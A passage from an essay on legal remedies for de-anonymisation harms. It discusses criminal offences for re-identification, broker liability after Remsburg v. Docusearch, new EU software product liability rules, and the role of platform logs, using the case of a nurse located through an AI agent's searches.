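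Section 171 probably doesn't cover the nurse anyway, because nobody de-identified the forum posts. A broader offence of naming any pseudonymous person would cover the case, but it would also cover much reporting and ordinary curiosity.

Such offences can also deter useful research. After researchers exposed the weakness of the medical claims file that Australia published in 2016, the government proposed up to two years in prison for re-identifying published government data. Critics objected that this would discourage the researchers who find such flaws. The bill lapsed in 2019.

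### Making companies pay for harm

Civil liability can extend to the company that supplied information as well as the person who used it. In 1999 a man paid Docusearch, an online information broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. The broker's subcontractor got the address by phoning her under a pretext. The man then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) that a broker selling information about people must take reasonable care not to expose them to an unreasonable risk, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results.

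This approach leaves each company to decide which checks are worth their cost, and it gives lookup services a reason to care about people who are not their customers. The many-hands problem makes it harder to apply to an agent that used ten services, because a court would have to decide whether the model's developer, the platform or the search company should have recognised the danger.

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability will cover software, including AI. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, but a loss of privacy does not count by itself. The nurse could therefore have a claim under these rules if the message led to a diagnosed illness, but would have to rely on data protection law for the loss of anonymity.

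Both criminal and civil cases need evidence of who did what. The nurse knows that a message arrived but may not know who sent it or how the sender found the address. The best evidence would usually be the platform's record of the search, so a government that relies on punishment still has to decide how long platforms should keep their logs.
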